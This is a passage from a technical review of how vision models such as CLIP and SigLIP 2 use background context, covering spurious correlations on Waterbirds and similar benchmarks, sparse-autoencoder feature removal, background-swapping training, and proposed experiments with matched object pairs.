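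It also isn't clear whether CLIP's more human-like use of scenes comes from language. CLIP was trained on about 300 times as many pictures as ImageNet contains, and they were far more varied. Training a network on the same pictures without the captions would show whether the text matters or whether a wider range of scenes is enough.

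## When does context dependence help a model, and when is it a spurious correlation?

A feature that responds to water can help a model recognise a duck, but it can also make the model mistake a crow on a beach for a duck. Whether the feature helps more than it hurts depends on how often birds appear against their usual backgrounds in the pictures the model will be used on.

### One background, three test sets

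Suppose 95% of a classifier's training pictures show a bird on its usual background, with waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. A classifier that uses only the background is right on 95% of new pictures with the same mix. On a balanced test, where half the birds of each kind are on each background, it scores 50%, no better than guessing. If every bird is on the wrong background, it scores 0%.

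Accuracy on the usual mix hides this weakness. Researchers therefore sort the test pictures into groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and report the lowest accuracy in any group:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g$$

The background reader's worst-group accuracy is 0%, however good its average looks.

A model may still benefit from using the background. Suppose the bird is clear in 80% of pictures and too blurred to identify in the rest. A classifier that uses only the bird gets the clear pictures right and guesses on the others, so it scores 80% + 10% = 90% on every test. Another classifier uses the bird when it is clear and the background when it isn't.

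| What the classifier reads | Usual mix (95% matched) | Balanced | All mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Bird only | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Bird, or background if the bird is unclear | 99% | 90% | 80% |

If a fraction $r$ of the images show the usual pairing, the last classifier's accuracy is $0.8 + 0.2r$. This is above 90% whenever $r$ is above one half, so using the background helps even when the pairing is much weaker than it was in training. It hurts accuracy only when unusual pairings are more common than usual ones.

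The bird-only classifier would still have higher worst-group accuracy, at 90% compared with 80%. It is the right choice if errors on rare groups are serious, or if nobody knows what mix of groups to expect. Someone whose pictures resemble the training set would lose nine points of overall accuracy by choosing it, with no benefit.

### How models fare when backgrounds shift

The example is close to the Waterbirds benchmark, which pastes photographed birds onto photographs of water or land. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained a convolutional network on these pictures and measured a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%. When they left out the 240 pictures with mismatched backgrounds, it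 fell to 33.4%. A small number of counterexamples evidently does a lot to stop a network relying on the background.

Models that never trained on Waterbirds also do badly on it. CLIP, using only written labels, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% in the same study, while Qwen3-VL, which the researchers told to ignore the background, reached 70.6%. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) reports 51.3% for another version of CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2, so the figure varies considerably with the version of the model and perhaps with the wording of the labels. The labels may be part of the problem. "Waterbird" describes the background as well as the bird, so a model trained to match pictures with captions may apply the word to any bird on water.

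Training a classifier on skewed images can lower its accuracy on unusual ones, even if the encoder stays the same. Zaazou and Thomas froze CLIP and trained a linear probe on a version of Waterbirds with no unusual pairings of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy was 24.5%, less than half of the same encoder's zero-shot accuracy with text labels. For SigLIP 2, it fell from 50.9% zero-shot to 21.9% with the probe. Each encoder's features were identical in both tests, so the extra errors must come from how the probe weighted them.

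Results on Spawrious, a benchmark of generated dog pictures, support the same conclusion. The benchmark ties each of four breeds to particular backgrounds in training and changes the backgrounds in the test. *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2026) reports that probes on frozen vision models averaged only 53.6% accuracy, even with the full training set. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) reports 95.3% for SigLIP 2, which was given the breed names but no training on the benchmark. The two studies used different models, so this comparison is rougher. Still, a good encoder's features evidently contain the breed, and training a probe on pictures that pair breeds with backgrounds does little to favor the breed over the background.

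Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a setting unrelated to shortcuts, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*. They studied a method that adapts CLIP to new classification tasks by adding a few learned tokens to its inputs. Most of the improvement came from new links between existing features and the classes, and little from new features becoming active. The same dictionary of features can therefore support either a robust classifier or a fragile one.

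Benchmarks made from real photographs are harder to interpret. CounterAnimal contains animals on common and rare backgrounds, such as polar bears on ice and on grass. Janouskova and colleagues measured an accuracy of 92.0% for SigLIP 2 on the common backgrounds and 82.4% on the rare ones. The backgrounds may not explain all of this difference, because the pictures in the harder set could be hard for other reasons. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) points out that the benchmark sorts its pictures by how well CLIP does on them, and argues that this is not enough to diagnose sensitivity to backgrounds.

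Results from Janouskova and colleagues support this objection. They also tested SigLIP 2 on crops that contained little more than the animal, and it scored 91.0% on the common set and 83.0% on the rare one. Removing most of the background shrank the gap only from 9.5 points to 7.9. The crops still include some background in the corners, but most of the gap probably comes from the animals themselves, which may be smaller, partly hidden or in odd poses in the rare set.

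### Removing features by their context dependence

A feature's CDS measures how far its activation moves when the crop shifts by one patch. Ro and colleagues removed either the high-CDS or the low-CDS features from CLIP, then trained new linear probes. The table shows the probes' accuracy on ImageNet and segmentation scores on ADE20K.

| Model and task | All features | Without high-CDS | Without low-CDS |
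|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16, ImageNet | 74.82 | 75.54 | 64.86 |
| CLIP-L/14, ImageNet | 80.82 | 81.28 | 78.30 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px, ImageNet | 80.69 | 82.11 | 82.89 |
| CLIP-B/16, segmentation | 25.87 | 26.02 | 11.65 |
| CLIP-L/14, segmentation | 26.66 | 26.44 | 13.89 |
| CLIP-L/14-336px, segmentation | 24.89 | 24.00 | 15.48 |

Removing the low-CDS features makes segmentation collapse, as one would expect if they hold most of the detail about individual patches. Removing the high-CDS features hardly changes segmentation and slightly raises ImageNet accuracy. Removing them also raised accuracy in every tested size of DINOv2, DeiT3 and SigLIP 2. These results alone don't establish that the context-sensitive features are shortcuts that a model is better off without.

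The experiment can't support that conclusion, partly because its test pictures come from the same kind of collection as its training pictures. A shortcut looks useful in such a test as long as the pairing it depends on still holds. If Ro and colleagues had run the experiment on the birds in the first table, the probe would have scored 90% without the background features and 95% without the bird features. Anyone going by those scores would keep the background features and discard the bird features.

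Retrained probes can also switch to other evidence. In CLIP-L/14-336px, removing either group of features raises accuracy. Each group on its own must contain enough information to classify the pictures, so the change in accuracy doesn't measure what either group contributes to the original model. Ro and colleagues suggest that removing some features may make the tokens easier for a linear probe to use.

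There are also more than twice as many low-CDS as high-CDS features in all three models, and removing more features would probably do more damage whatever they represented. The researchers don't report removing random groups of the same sizes, which would have checked for this. They also ran five trials with random training settings for each condition and reported the one that scored best on the validation set, so gains of half a point may be partly due to luck.

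Even a perfect version of this experiment would not separate robust features from spurious ones, because the CDS doesn't measure how much a classifier relies on context. A feature that fires on water, wherever the water is, has a low CDS because it stays on the water when the crop shifts. But this is the kind of feature that misleads a bird classifier. A classifier can depend heavily on the background by adding up features that each depend only on their own patch. Conversely, a high-CDS feature may carry information about the bird that the network stores in patches outside the bird.

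### Removing suspect features and testing under a shift

A better test picks features by what they represent, removes them without retraining the classifier, and uses pictures in which the usual pairing fails. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, did this with CLIP-B/32. To find features for an unwanted attribute $A$, such as a water background, they compared each feature's average activation on pictures with and without it. They selected the features

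$$F = \{\, j : \mathbb{E}_{A}[f_j] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{not } A}[f_j] + \tau \,\}$$

and set them to zero in one layer at a time. They chose the threshold $\tau$ on validation pictures in two ways. The strict setting looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together, while the relaxed one accepted losses of up to 4% in other groups to help the worst one.

The experiments used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task on CelebA was to classify gender without relying on blond hair. The table gives the best result over all layers and autoencoders.

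| Dataset | Setting | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Nothing removed | 22.4% | 68.8% |
| Waterbirds | Strict | 24.6% | 69.0% |
| Waterbirds | Relaxed | 36.6% | 70.1% |
| CelebA | Nothing removed | 77.8% | 92.8% |
| CelebA | Strict | 81.1% | 93.6% |
| CelebA | Relaxed | 86.7% | 94.7% |

Overall accuracy didn't fall in any of these cases. Removing random features left worst-group accuracy almost unchanged, so the selected features were responsible for some of the errors. The strict result on Waterbirds is weak evidence, because most layers showed no improvement and a two-point gain is small for the best of many attempts. The relaxed result is more convincing, but the model still misclassified nearly two thirds of its worst group. Suppressing the features that respond most to water or land evidently leaves plenty of other information about the background.

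Zaazou and Thomas included DIAL in their comparisons, another method based on sparse autoencoders, which doesn't need background labels. It also produced moderate gains in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, from 51.3% to 59.7% for CLIP and from 50.9% to 56.4% for SigLIP 2.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, removed one feature for each of seven ImageNet classes with known shortcuts. One class was "freight car", which a supervised vision transformer associates with graffiti. To find each feature, they took one picture of the class and estimated which features in the last layer contributed most to the model's answer, then which features in the layer before contributed most to those, and so on back to the start. A person then picked out the suspect feature from the resulting chain. For freight cars, the chain included features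 for graffiti, containers and wheels.

To test the removal, the researchers used pictures that contain the shortcut without the object, such as graffiti with no freight car. They measured the AUC, which for freight cars is the probability that a random picture of a freight car gets a higher "freight car" score than a random picture of graffiti alone. After the removal, the average AUC across classes rose from 0.854 to 0.904, so the model put about a third fewer pairs in the wrong order. A method that analysed every training picture in each class reached 0.917.

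Overall accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, but accuracy on the seven classes concerned could have fallen much more. They make up 0.7% of ImageNet's thousand classes, so a loss of 14 points in each would lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. The researchers don't report worst-group accuracy, which would have shown how well the model recognizes freight cars without graffiti.

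Removing features can help where hiding the background doesn't, because cues such as graffiti and blond hair lie on the object itself. A mask around the freight car, for example, would keep the graffiti. Neither study measured the CDS of the features it removed, so the results don't show whether features that respond to distant parts of an image are more likely to be shortcuts than features that respond to their own patch.

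### Replacing the background during training

Larger gains on Waterbirds come from changing the training images. Roder and Schweighofer trained a small detector on 287 images to separate birds from backgrounds. They cut out every bird in the training set, filled the holes by inpainting, and pasted birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds while training the classifier. Worst-group accuracy reached 92.2%, compared with 33.4% for ordinary training, even when the original images included no unusual pairings of bird and background.

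Several established methods failed under the same conditions because they need examples in which the pairing doesn't hold. One method, which retrains the last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group, scored 90.7% with the 240 unusual pictures in the training data and 15.1% without them.

Zaazou and Thomas retrained the image encoder itself. They first asked how CLIP represents an object on a background. If $v_a$ is its vector for the object alone, $v_b$ for the background alone and $v_{ab}$ for the two together, they measured

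$$S = \frac{v_{ab} \cdot (v_a + v_b)}{\lVert v_{ab} \rVert \, \lVert v_a + v_b \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the vector for the combined picture points in the same direction as the sum of the vectors for its parts. Over 300,000 combinations, the average was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2. The researchers conclude that models trained on captions largely add the background's vector to the object's, which would explain why the background remains so easy to recover from the combined vector.

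However, the scores are high partly because such models produce rather similar vectors even for unrelated pictures. If every pair among the three vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.7 for this reason alone, the score would be $1.4/\sqrt{3.4} \approx 0.76$. Such a baseline for each model would make the comparison between models more informative.

Their method relies on this additive structure. They paste the same bird onto many random backgrounds and average the resulting vectors. The bird's contribution stays the same, while the backgrounds' contributions average to roughly the same vector for every bird, so they can't help tell birds apart. They then train the encoder to produce this averaged vector when it sees the bird on any new background. With no unusual pairings in the probe's training set, worst-group accuracy rose from 24.5% to 91.8% for CLIP and from 21.9% to 92.7% for SigLIP 2.

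Some of this gain comes from training on similar pictures, since the researchers took their birds and backgrounds from the same photograph collections that Waterbirds uses. As a control, they trained CLIP on the same composites with ordinary labels and got 71.4%. The averaged vectors therefore add about 20 points beyond the effect of training on similar pictures. On real photographs of similar-looking birds, the method improved worst-group accuracy by more than ten points over the original encoders.

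In another experiment, they replaced the averaged vectors with two arbitrary ones, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%, but on the two pairs of real birds it was 11.7% and 7.1%. An encoder can therefore score highly on Waterbirds after losing much of the information it needs to tell other birds apart.

Separating the object from its background may also be too crude. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) argues that simple masks give vision transformers only limited robustness because they don't show which parts define the object. Elisha et al. instead trained models to rely on parts such as a bird's wings and long beak, and found that this worked better than ordinary object masks on benchmarks with distribution shifts.

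### When discarding context hurts

Models that learn to ignore backgrounds can lose the ability to recognise them. After Zaazou and Thomas retrained CLIP, it was better at naming birds without further training, but its ability to name scenes such as an ocean or an attic collapsed, and it became much worse at recognising objects outside the class it was retrained on, such as windmills. The researchers accept these losses in exchange for robustness in areas such as medical imaging, but they would make a model unsuitable if people also used it to search for photographs of beaches.

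Context can also be the best evidence available. The 2025 review *Context in object detection* gives the example of a keyboard that is hard to identify on its own in a low-quality picture. The third bird classifier relies on the background in such cases. Janouskova and colleagues object to treating every frequent pairing as spurious, and note that the owners standing beside a dog may be the best clue to which dog it is. They also describe an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues on part of ImageNet, in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the pictures that an object-only classifier got wrong.

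To keep both kinds of evidence, Janouskova and colleagues classify each picture twice, once in full and once cropped to an object. A detector proposes several crops and gives each a weight $w_k$ for how much it looks like a complete object. If the classifier's confidence in its answer is $p_k$ for crop $k$ and $p_F$ for the full picture, the method takes the crop with the highest $w_k p_k$ and uses its answer if

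$$w_k p_k > w_1 p_F$$

where $w_1$ is the highest weight of any crop. Otherwise it uses the answer for the full picture. In one example, CLIP calls a cropped object a plug with 46% confidence and the full picture a car with 80%, and the rule correctly chooses the car. In another, CLIP is 99% confident that the crop shows an apple and 89% confident that the full picture shows a tennis ball, and the rule correctly chooses the apple.

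The table shows SigLIP 2's accuracy with each kind of input. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, ObjectNet deliberately varies the background and viewpoint, and Hard ImageNet contains classes that are strongly correlated with their backgrounds.

| Test pictures | Full picture | Object crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |
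| ImageNet-A | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| ObjectNet | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |

Cropping loses five points on ordinary ImageNet pictures and gains almost four on ImageNet-A. The combination is at least as good as the full picture on every test except Hard ImageNet, though part of the combination's advantage may come simply from averaging out errors over two attempts.

Much of the 17-point loss on Hard ImageNet, which looks like the strongest case for context, may come from crops of the wrong object. When the researchers told the detector what to look for, a supervised network did better with the combined method than with full pictures. Claims about the benefits of removing the background have a similar problem. On ObjectNet, cropping to the object raised the same network's accuracy from 25.7% to 39.3%, but cropping to the centre of the picture raised it to 37.5%. Most of the gain could therefore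 come from enlarging the object rather than hiding a misleading scene.

Fungi are a more natural case of useful context, because many species grow in particular surroundings and often appear beside others of their kind. On a benchmark of fungus photographs, cropping lowered the accuracy of BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for biology, from 18.6% to 13.6%. A supervised network trained on crops scored 45.0%, compared with 47.6% for one trained on full pictures and 48.2% for the two combined. The detector was less precise on fungi, which may explain some of the loss, but knowing what a mushroom was growing on would also help a mycologist identify it.

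The combined method does less well when the full-picture classifier has learned a strong shortcut. On Spawrious, a supervised network scored 37.9% on full pictures and 94.3% when trained and tested on crops, but the combination reached only 83.0%. The rule compares confidence, and a classifier that has learned to recognise breeds by their backgrounds can be very confident when the background is misleading.

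## Which experiments could tell the interpretations apart?

Many tests so far change several things at once, such as a patch's position and its surroundings, or an object's scene and its support. A better test would change only one thing, for which the interpretations predict different effects, and record both how strongly a feature fires and where.

In the table, the columns for position statistics, co-occurrence statistics and contextual reasoning give the expected effect on a feature's total strength. The storage column gives the expected effect on where the feature fires, because the storage interpretation explains only that.

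| Intervention | Position statistics | Co-occurrence statistics | Contextual reasoning | Storage (location) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change position embeddings but not surroundings | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same | May jump |
| Change surroundings but not position | Stays the same | Falls if the new surroundings are unusual for the object | Falls if a relevant relation is lost | May jump |
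| Shuffle the layout but keep the contents | Changes | Stays the same | Falls | May jump |
| Break a relation while keeping pair frequency equal | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes | No systematic move |
| Move an outlier token | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same | Follows the token |
| Retrain on altered statistics | Follows the new positions | Follows the new pairings | Survives if the relation still holds | Stays tied to outlier tokens |

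The most informative change to a picture is to break the relation between two objects while keeping the pair equally frequent, because only the contextual reasoning interpretation predicts that the feature's strength will change. Changing the surroundings is less decisive, since people also do worse at recognizing an object in the wrong scene.

### Changing position or surroundings alone

In a model that adds position embeddings at the input, such as CLIP, researchers could shift the whole grid of position embeddings by a few rows without changing the pixels. Most neighbouring patches would still have neighbouring embeddings, so this shift, unlike the swaps by Mannes and colleagues, would preserve the arrangement of the scene except at the seam where the grid wraps around.

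The same test would not work in a model with rotary encoding, such as DINOv3, because adding the same amount to every coordinate leaves the relative positions unchanged. Removing the rotations is no better. When Mannes and colleagues switched them off in only the first six blocks, the later blocks rebuilt 50–71% of the lost spatial structure. Switching them off in every block removes the arrangement of the patches along with their positions. A better test for these models is to slide the image itself with wraparound, as Pawlowsky and colleagues did with DINOv2.

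Researchers could adapt the composites that Bersch and colleagues made to change only the surroundings. They would paste one cutout at the same place and size on many backgrounds, then run a sparse autoencoder on the patch tokens. The collection has at least four cutouts for each of 915 classes, enough to check that a result doesn't depend on one odd example.

Researchers can already move an outlier token by editing register neurons. The missing step is to run a dictionary on the edited tokens and check whether the high-CDS features move too.

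### Shuffling the layout

Shuffling patches of a kitchen image breaks up the stove and also changes its position relative to the sink. If a feature then stops firing, the cause could be either change.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using pictures whose patches form one recognisable object in one order and a different object in another. The objects come from nine categories, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects. A model that used only the set of patches would give the same answer twice and never get credit. A model that guessed at random would get credit for about $1/81 \approx 1.2\%$ of pairs.

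DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP, a relative of CLIP, had the highest scores. Supervised models with similar accuracy on ordinary pictures scored lower. The paper attributes the difference to training objectives, but the leading models typically learned from many more pictures, which could also matter.

These results count against the idea that such models merely collect local patches. But they test how parts are arranged within one object, and a network could learn how the parts of a rabbit fit together without representing where a hydrant is relative to a mailbox. A similar test for scenes would have to move whole objects while keeping each one intact.

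### Breaking one rule at a time

Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, came close to such a test before sparse autoencoders were used on vision transformers. They rendered 15,773 pictures of household objects in virtual apartments. In separate conditions, they lifted objects 25 centimetres into the air, put them in unlikely places (such as a microwave in a bathroom), or enlarged them to two to four times their normal size. They always centred the object in the frame, so its position there couldn't explain the results.

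People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and named the marked object in one word. All three violations lowered their accuracy. The effect of size is especially surprising because larger objects are normally easier to recognise. Small objects floating in the air were slightly harder to name than the same objects shown without surroundings.

The researchers also built a model that processes a close crop of the object and the full picture separately, then combines them with attention. Across 12 conditions, its accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89. However, a version that used only the crop also reached 0.89, so the match is poor evidence that the model used context as people do. The conditions combined six kinds of context with two object sizes, and both people and the model were more accurate on larger objects, which may account for much of the correlation.

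Later benchmarks repeat parts of this design on newer models. Merlo and colleagues varied how well an object suits its scene, but not whether anything supports it. *Multimodal Language Models Cannot Spot Spatial Inconsistencies* (2026) tests a different rule, that a static scene must look consistent from two camera positions. The researchers break this rule by taking an object from a third view of the same scene and pasting it into one of the two pictures. The object keeps its shape and texture but has the wrong pose for that camera. The models fail to spot the inconsistency, but the test measures complete systems, and their vision encoders may still contain the information needed to detect it.

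*Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (2022) provides more pictures, with 72,137 that violate expected co-occurrence and 33,899 that violate expected size. However, it defines unusual pairings coarsely, by whether objects belong indoors or outdoors, and it has no set in which only the relation between two objects changes. It could therefore help with the second row of the table but not the fourth.

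### Retraining on altered statistics

Editing images shows what a feature in a trained model responds to. To find out whether a regularity in the training data caused the feature, researchers have to change that regularity and retrain the model. Bruintjes and van Gemert did this for position in CIFAR-10-Position, though they measured how much a classifier relied on position overall, not how its individual features responded.

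*Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Aubret, Triesch and Teulière, 2026) studies training methods such as DINO, which teach a network to give similar representations to two crops of one photograph. Those crops often show different things, such as a mug in one and food in the other. On ImageNet, a classifier gave the two crops different labels about 15% of the time. Training may therefore pull the representations of mugs and food together.

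To test this, the researchers cut objects out of their backgrounds and sorted them into ten contexts, such as kitchen and savanna. They then compared each object's representation with those of ten other objects, one from each context, and checked whether the closest match came from the object's own context. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. DINO's representations matched the context 43.5% of the time at the output of the vision transformer and 50.3% in the projection head, a few extra layers that researchers normally discard after training. A dictionary trained on the transformer's tokens may therefore miss some of what the network learned about co-occurrence. Visual similarity could also account for part of both scores, since objects that occur together, such as forks and knives, can also look alike.

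A second experiment avoids that problem. Aubret and colleagues randomly divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 300 groups, so that boats might share a group with elephants. During training, they sometimes replaced the second picture of a matching pair with one from another class in the same group. Doing this 30% of the time raised classification accuracy by up to 5.52%, but accuracy fell again when they did it more often. Because the groups were random, the gain must come from the repeated pairing itself, not from any natural connection between the classes.

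This is good evidence that co-occurrence shapes what a network learns, but it doesn't explain features like "Despair". The boat and the elephant were in separate pictures, so attention couldn't carry information between them. The researchers also measured accuracy and didn't check whether any boat feature began to respond to elephants. A closer test would put both objects in one picture and inspect the features afterwards.

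In *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, Mannes (2026) trained small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet classes. For one version, Mannes reshuffled the patches at every training step but left the position embeddings in order, so the network had no stable layout to learn from.

Mannes then shuffled the patches at test time. In normally trained networks, tokens with neighbouring position embeddings still resembled each other, although their patches no longer came from neighbouring parts of the image. In the network trained on shuffled patches, this resemblance disappeared. Position-based structure evidently requires a consistent patch layout during training as well as position embeddings.

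The shuffled training also made the network more fragile. Mannes measured

$$\text{fragility} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on damaged pictures}}{\text{accuracy on clean pictures}}$$

Under heavy JPEG compression, fragility was about 0.66 after shuffled training, 0.43 after normal training with learned position embeddings, and 0.30 after normal training with rotary encoding. A network that was 70% accurate on clean pictures would fall to about 24%, 40% and 49%, respectively.

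Constant shuffling removes both position statistics and every spatial relation, so the experiment can't show which of them the network needed. Sliding each training picture by a random amount, with wraparound, would remove most position statistics but keep most relations. Mannes also compared whole tokens, so the results don't show which individual features the altered training removed.

### When do these features arise during training?

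If broad-context features appeared at the same point in training as outlier tokens, that would support the storage reading. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed features through training, but their study can't settle this. They trained a very small vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 passes through the data and fitted sparse autoencoders to its class token at many checkpoints and layers.

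Features became more specific as training went on. After the first pass, 70 of 825 features (8%) responded mainly to one ImageNet class. This share rose to 27% after 100 passes and 33% at the end. Features in deeper layers settled first. Some features moved between layers, mostly early in training and usually towards earlier layers.

None of this measures how much of the image a feature uses. A feature specific to ducks could depend on the bird, the water or both. The class token has no position in the image, so the CDS can't apply to it. Järve and colleagues leave patch tokens to future work.

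Image-wide information may reach background patches before outliers form. This is only a hint, because it comes from comparing when outliers appear in DINOv2 with the early spread of object information in a different model, a supervised transformer. Scoring patch features at a series of checkpoints in one model would show whether the number of high-CDS features jumps when outliers appear.

### An experiment with matched pairs

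A feasible test could use the pitcher and glass from Green and Hummel's experiment, and other objects that face in a direction, such as desk lamps and watering cans. Turning the pitcher around breaks its relation to the glass but changes nothing else about the two objects.

A rendering program places a pitcher in the middle of a table, facing left or right, with a glass to its left or right. Each scene therefore has four pictures. The pitcher faces the glass in two of them and faces away from it in the other two. In each set of two, the pitcher faces each way once and the glass is on each side once, so both sets show the same objects, together equally often and in the same positions.

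A second group of pictures replaces the glass with something that rarely appears beside a pitcher, such as a boot. Familiar and rare partners can be identified by counting how often objects appear together in labelled photographs. Twelve directed objects with two partners each, in 100 scenes, would require 9,600 pictures, about 1% of the number Bersch and colleagues made.

**Strength.** Let $f_{ds}$ be a feature's average value over all patches when the pitcher faces direction $d$ and its partner is on side $s$. The relation score is

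$$R = \frac{f_{LL} + f_{RR}}{2} - \frac{f_{LR} + f_{RL}}{2}$$

Suppose a pitcher adds 2 to a feature's value when it faces left and 6 when it faces right, and a glass adds 5 when it is on the left and 1 when it is on the right. The feature's value is 7 in both scenes where the pitcher faces the glass, and 3 and 11 in the two scenes where it faces away. Both pairs average 7, so $R = 7 - 7 = 0$. A feature with a value of 8 when the pitcher faces the glass and 2 when it faces away has $R = 8 - 2 = 6$.

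The calculation has to use values from before the autoencoder sets weak activations to zero. If the feature that adds up evidence had a threshold of 5, its final activations would be 2 and 2 facing the glass, and 0 and 6 facing away. $R$ would then be −1, even though the feature only adds. The final activations are still useful for measuring how strongly a feature fires in each picture.

To test where the feature activates, the researchers record how much of the activation in each picture falls on the pitcher, on its partner, on outlier tokens and elsewhere. Ro and colleagues count a token in CLIP-B/16 as an outlier if its norm is above 60. The researchers then find this model's register neurons, move the outliers to a chosen patch, and use the earth mover's distance to compare the feature's maps before and after the move. They also compare the raw totals, because the CDS discards them.

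The main group of features consists of high-CDS features from the CLIP-B/16 dictionary that fire on the rendered scenes. It should also include low-CDS features that fire away from the object they depend on. Han and colleagues' attribution method can help find these. The control group consists of features that fire on their own content, such as glass or wood, matched to the main group for how often and how strongly they fire. Randomly swapping the "toward" and "away" labels within scenes shows how large $R$ can be by chance.

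Among hundreds of features, some will have a high $R$ by chance, so the researchers should select promising features on half of the scenes and test them on the other half. With 50 test scenes for a pair of objects, an effect of half a standard deviation would be about 3.5 standard errors from zero.

If no feature has a high $R$, the relation may be missing from the dictionary or from the model. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026), which studies how frozen vision models represent the direction from which a camera views two objects, suggests a way to find out which. It averages the tokens in a small square inside each object and joins the two averages, $a$ and $b$, into one vector $[a; b]$.

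A linear probe could be trained on this vector to separate "toward" from "away". If the tokens encoded the pitcher's direction and the partner's side only separately, the probe's scores for the two "toward" pictures would have the same sum as its scores for the two "away" pictures, so it could classify at most three of the four correctly. Accuracy clearly above 75% on new scenes would mean that the network had already combined direction and side.

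| Reading of a feature | Outcome that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Position statistics | Its strength stays the same when the whole picture slides with wraparound |
| Co-occurrence statistics | $R$ is clearly above zero, or a rare partner activates the feature as strongly as a familiar one |
| Contextual reasoning | $R$ is near zero for familiar and rare partners, although the probe scores well above 75% |
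| Storage | The activation stays where it was when the outlier moves |

A positive $R$ for glasses but not boots would suggest that the feature encodes a familiar arrangement, which is more than co-occurrence but less than a relation that generalizes to new pairs. A positive $R$ for both would be the strongest evidence for contextual reasoning. The rare partners should range from vases, which resemble glasses, to boots, which don't. If $R$ shrinks as the resemblance decreases, the network may only be extending what it learned about glasses.

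A feature may fire less for a boot simply because it responds to glass, so the image set should include pictures of each partner alone. Rendered rooms may also look too different from photographs to activate features learned from photographs. Repeating the test with a smaller set of photographs, taken on an actual table, would show whether this affects the result.

Researchers could also use the same pictures to train two groups of small networks from scratch. The two training sets would have the same objects, positions and pair counts, but pitchers would face glasses 90% of the time in one set and 50% in the other. Each group would need several networks, because dictionaries vary from one training run to the next. This should be feasible, since Mannes's networks had only about 22 million parameters and trained for 60 passes through the data. If features with a high $R$ appeared only in the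 90% group, the frequency of the arrangement would be their cause. If they appeared equally in both groups, that frequency could not explain them.
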